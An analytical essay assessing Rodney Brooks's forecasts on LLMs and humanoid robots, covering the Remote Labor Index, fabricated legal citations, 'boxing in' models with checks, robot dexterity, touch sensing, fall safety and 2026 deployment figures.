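Brooks's claim that tasks will shift while jobs remain is still undecided. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result supported Brooks at the time, but it is more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since. The index also measures how well agents complete whole projects, not whether employers cut jobs.

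Brooks has a stronger case on reliability. He argued that a system that picks likely next words will mix facts with fabrications, and that users can't know in advance which they will get. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, such as code that passes its tests. This makes correct answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In January 2026 Brooks pointed to lawyers and judges who had used LLMs to write briefs and opinions that cited made-up precedents. An LLM can write a fluent legal argument that cites nonexistent cases, which is a good example of why he warned against inferring competence from performance.

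### "Boxing in" LLMs, and what might replace them

In January 2026 Brooks argued that more training does not necessarily improve LLMs, but that "boxing things in does", meaning surrounding them with mechanisms that limit or check their output. He had earlier called for boxes around AI systems in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that computing power alone would not deal with the huge number of rare situations that can arise.

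His best example was coding assistants. When he first used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to a new Apple chip. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. He found out when his linker, which joins the parts of a program, reported that they were missing. A modern coding assistant can run the linker itself, read the error and try again.

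This supports Brooks's case for checks but not his doubts about training. Coding assistants mostly run on general-purpose LLMs, which have improved a great deal through training. Brooks also praised Google's Gemini for linking to its sources. Links help readers check an answer, but they don't show which training data produced it. For the decade to 2036, he predicts that LLMs able to explain this will be key to successful products.

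Brooks's latest essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), is more generous about the technology. He granted in November that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success", but argued that they may stop being the best solution to new problems, as steam power did from about 1900. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712 and later powered factories, trains and ocean-going ships, but steam lost to petrol in cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes. Steam turbines, which date from 1884, still generate much of the world's electricity. Brooks wrote that nobody knows when machine learning will reach the same point, and that researchers should work on successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. In January he had predicted that no clear replacement for today's artificial neurons, whose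 basic design dates from 1960, would emerge by 2036.

This is sensible advice on what research to fund, but it is little help in forecasting AI. Steam transformed the world repeatedly for almost two centuries before it stalled, so the comparison is compatible with machine learning stalling next year or in the 22nd century. Unlike steam engines, which could not help anyone invent the petrol engine, AI agents already do some of the research at the companies that build them, so finding a successor to current methods may take much less time than Brooks's history suggests.

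## Humanoid robots: why Brooks expected little for 25 years

In January 2024 Brooks wrote that humanoid robots would "not play any significant role for at least another 25 years". A humanoid has a roughly human form, usually with two arms and, in current designs, often two legs. None of his 43 predictions from 2018 mentions humanoids, and he explained that he had left them out because he expected so little of them. That may well be true, but he didn't publish that opinion in 2018, so nobody can check it, and his forecast counts only from 2024.

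Twenty-five years from January 2024 is 2049, a year before the period Brooks labels NIML ("not in my lifetime") begins. He did not define "significant role". His newer predictions for the decade to 2036 are more specific. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids to stay too unsafe for close contact with people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems.

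Four of the 2018 predictions cover abilities that developers now promise humanoids will have, though a robot of any shape could fulfil them.

| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 |
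| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 |
| A robot can carry a package the last ten yards, from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployed systems NET 2028 |

Only the prediction about hands has a BY date, so a delay can prove only that one wrong. Brooks wrote "I hope!" beside it.

### The humanoids Brooks built

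Brooks's group at MIT began building its first humanoid, Cog, in 1992. Later ones included Kismet, a head with an expressive face, and Domo. His company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. Baxter had two arms, Sawyer had one, and neither had legs. One Sawyer worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and logged 35,236 hours. Brooks reproduced a slide from a 1998 talk to show that he was making much the same sales pitch then as humanoid companies make now.

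Few people know as much as Brooks about keeping robots working in factories. But his experience is a weaker guide to what today's learning methods can achieve, because Rethink stopped selling robots before most of those methods existed.

### Appearance, reliability and cost

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks argued that customers judge what a robot can do by its appearance, and reject it if it can't do what they expect. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is a flat disc that doesn't look able to climb stairs or clean windows, so nobody is disappointed that it can't. A humanoid looks able to do whatever a person can, so customers will expect that of it.

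Another of Brooks's laws is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another decade for each further "nine". A robot that handled 1,000 objects a day would fail about once a day at 99.9%, and about once every ten days at 99.99%. The ten-year figure is a rule of thumb from his career rather than a measured rate. He has applied this law to humanoids, and concluded in 2025 that the first profitable deployment with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

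He also doubts that humanoids will become as cheap as enthusiasts expect. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks (2025) wrote that chip designers had halved the current in a circuit about 22 times, but a robot's motors can't shrink like that because they have to move loads. He guessed that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to a quarter, but not far enough to provide labour at pennies an hour.

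He is right about motors, but humanoids don't need to become that cheap. The company 1X prices its Neo home robot at $20,000, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. If a Neo could work 4,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $1 an hour before electricity and repairs. That is far less than a worker costs in a rich country, so the main obstacle is that Neo can't yet do the work.

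### The wrong data and the wrong thing to learn

Brooks made his most detailed case in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He objected to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. The companies hoped that enough video would teach a neural network to control a robot's hands, much as enough text had taught LLMs to write.

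Brooks replied that earlier successes in machine learning had depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers who had worked out what listeners need to hear. Image recognition networks copy part of the structure of the brain's visual system. LLMs receive text divided into tokens. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

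Brooks cited two videos to show how much touch matters. They come from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and video does not record what they sense.

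His other complaint was about what the robots learn. Developers usually train a policy, which turns current sensor readings into the robot's next movement. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan, such as gripping the match, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step. If so, a robot would have to learn both how to plan and how to adjust the plan in response to touch. In January 2026 he was confident that both complaints would hold for the next ten years, but less sure of a third argument, that learning might be the wrong approach.

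Readers raised some good objections under the essay. One was impressed that the woman took only about 20 seconds to find a new way to light a match, after a lifetime of relying on her fingertips. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that she couldn't do many factory jobs because workers often have to handle things they can't see.

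A third reader pointed out that sceptics had once thought LLMs could not master language without experience of the physical world. This objection is awkward for Brooks, who was one of them. But the same reader gave the best answer to it, which is that LLMs had the whole internet to learn from and no such store of data exists for dexterity.

When another reader suggested adding different kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he was only ruling out learning from ordinary cameras. That is much narrower than the claim in his title. A company could accept it and start collecting touch data, as Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT already does with a robot hand attached to a person's glove. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels the forces on its joints.

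### The danger of a falling robot

People walk with springy legs, and their tendons store energy from one step to the next. Today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by making rapid corrections with powerful motors. If a correction fails, the robot falls with its legs still moving fast, and they can badly injure anyone in the way. Cutting the power doesn't remove the energy already in the legs.

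The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks therefore warned people not to assume that a full-sized humanoid is safe because they feel safe beside a half-sized one, and advised them to stay three metres away from any full-sized one that is walking. If anything, he understated the danger, because toppling over releases 16 times as much energy when eight times the weight falls twice as far.

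Brooks once stood much too close to Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, when it fell. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied that factories can keep humanoids in areas separate from people. The commenter called 24 months, or until late 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave those areas. Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

Many manufacturers are now introducing lighter robots, which are less dangerous. But as Brooks pointed out, a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person who leans on it, and care of the elderly is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

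### The case for humanoids

Developers want humanoids because homes, factories and tools already suit the human body. Figure's chief executive argues that the alternative is millions of different robots, each with its own task. Figure also expects humanoids to learn unusually well from videos of people, because the robots see and move in similar ways to people. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines humanoids in care homes in 2036, fetching coffee and clean sheets so that overworked staff have time for the residents. It adds that this will remain fiction unless the robots are safe.

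Elon Musk is staking Tesla's growth on its Optimus humanoid, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026). TechSpot reported that he has said Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030. In September 2026 he predicted more than a billion humanoids within ten years, according to Gomez's *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans* (2026).

These forecasts are extravagant, but robots have improved. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To train one, people typically guide a robot through a short task hundreds of times. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, enough to fold towels.

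A useful household robot would also have to do tasks nobody had shown it. Physical Intelligence reported signs of this in a model called π0.7. A robot running it came close to getting a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently by combining skills from other tasks. But according to Newsroom America, the company afterwards discovered that the training data had included a little relevant material, which might account for what the robot did. This makes π0.7 weaker evidence that robots can generalise, although a robot that needed only a few examples of each task would still be a big advance.

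Robots still fail to complete most realistic household tasks in tests. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that in early 2026 the best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench, a set of short, tidy tasks, but the best team fully completed only 12.4% of tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, which is based on realistic household activities. Both tests use simulated robots, so they leave out many of the problems that touch and falls cause for physical robots.

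### What humanoids were doing by late 2026

Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nearly 90% of them Chinese, according to Omdia and Unitree figures cited by Newsroom America. Far fewer do paid work without human help, though nobody seems to have published a count. Agility's robots do real but simple jobs, such as moving bins. Musk said in January 2026 that some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* denied that any were doing meaningful work there, and noted that Musk had earlier promised to make the robots for other companies by 2026.

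Much of the remaining work involves teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. According to *Humanoid robots step up their game*, the Chinese company UBTECH sent more than 1,000 of its Walker S2 humanoids to factories in 2025, but people still operate them remotely for many activities, partly to collect training data. Neo needs a remote operator for most tasks. Jonathan Hurst of Agility, who has good reason to be optimistic about humanoids, thinks it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes.

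Public shows are even less informative. When Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024, Musk promised that they would "walk among you", according to Understanding AI. Brooks wrote that people were controlling the robots remotely. In February 2026 Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts with human dancers in Beijing. The performance took excellent balance, but a rehearsed routine on a known stage doesn't show that a robot could cross a cluttered bedroom.

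So far, Brooks is right that humanoids play no significant role. But less than three of his 25 years have passed, and current robots are poor evidence about the 2040s. His confidence about such a long period is hard to justify, particularly after he misjudged LLMs.

### The predictions Brooks graded early

In the summer of 2026, Brooks marked his predictions for elder care and deployed delivery robots as correct, about 18 months early. Both predictions will very likely hold. He wrote that no robot could reliably perform even one of the elder-care tasks, and the milestone requires several. For delivery, he cited a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and leaves a package on a front step. He thought robots were still not much closer to doing this for real, and his delivery milestone also requires the robot to get inside the house.

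Brooks also said nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any US home. This seems true of humanoids. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate houses well but can't handle steps. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying real homes that were not in their training data, but these couldn't climb steps either.

Small four-legged robots are harder to judge because many can climb stairs. In January 2026 Brooks refused to count them as home robots, saying that their flailing legs endanger children and that they can only scramble about. The 2018 prediction requires only that the robot navigate, so he was adding conditions, as he did with driverless taxis. He could have relied on his original wording, because nobody has shown a four-legged robot navigating "just about any" home. He also noted that they still slip and can't open doors.

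### What will count as a humanoid

Brooks expects plenty of humanoids by about 2040, but with wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups instead of fingers. He predicts that people will still call them humanoids. This would suit him commercially, since Robust.AI makes wheeled robots. The forecast is also sensible, because wheels avoid most of the danger of falling and warehouse floors rarely require legs. In *Robots That Work*, Tinelli thought that anyone building or investing in humanoids should read the essay.

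The change of meaning would make his 25-year claim very hard to grade. If wheeled machines with grippers did much of the world's warehouse work in 2040, their makers could say that humanoids had arrived nine years before Brooks allowed. He could reply that he had meant robots with legs and humanlike hands. But he calls Baxter and Sawyer humanoids when he describes his own experience, and they had no legs and used grippers or suction cups. To be consistent, he would have to count the wheeled machines too. In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, he more carefully called Baxter and Sawyer "humanoid-ish".

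His predictions for 2036 should be easier to judge because they concern hands and walking, whatever people call the robot. "Pathetic" is still a matter of opinion, but Holson has proposed 15 tasks that could serve as a test. In one, the robot must hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.
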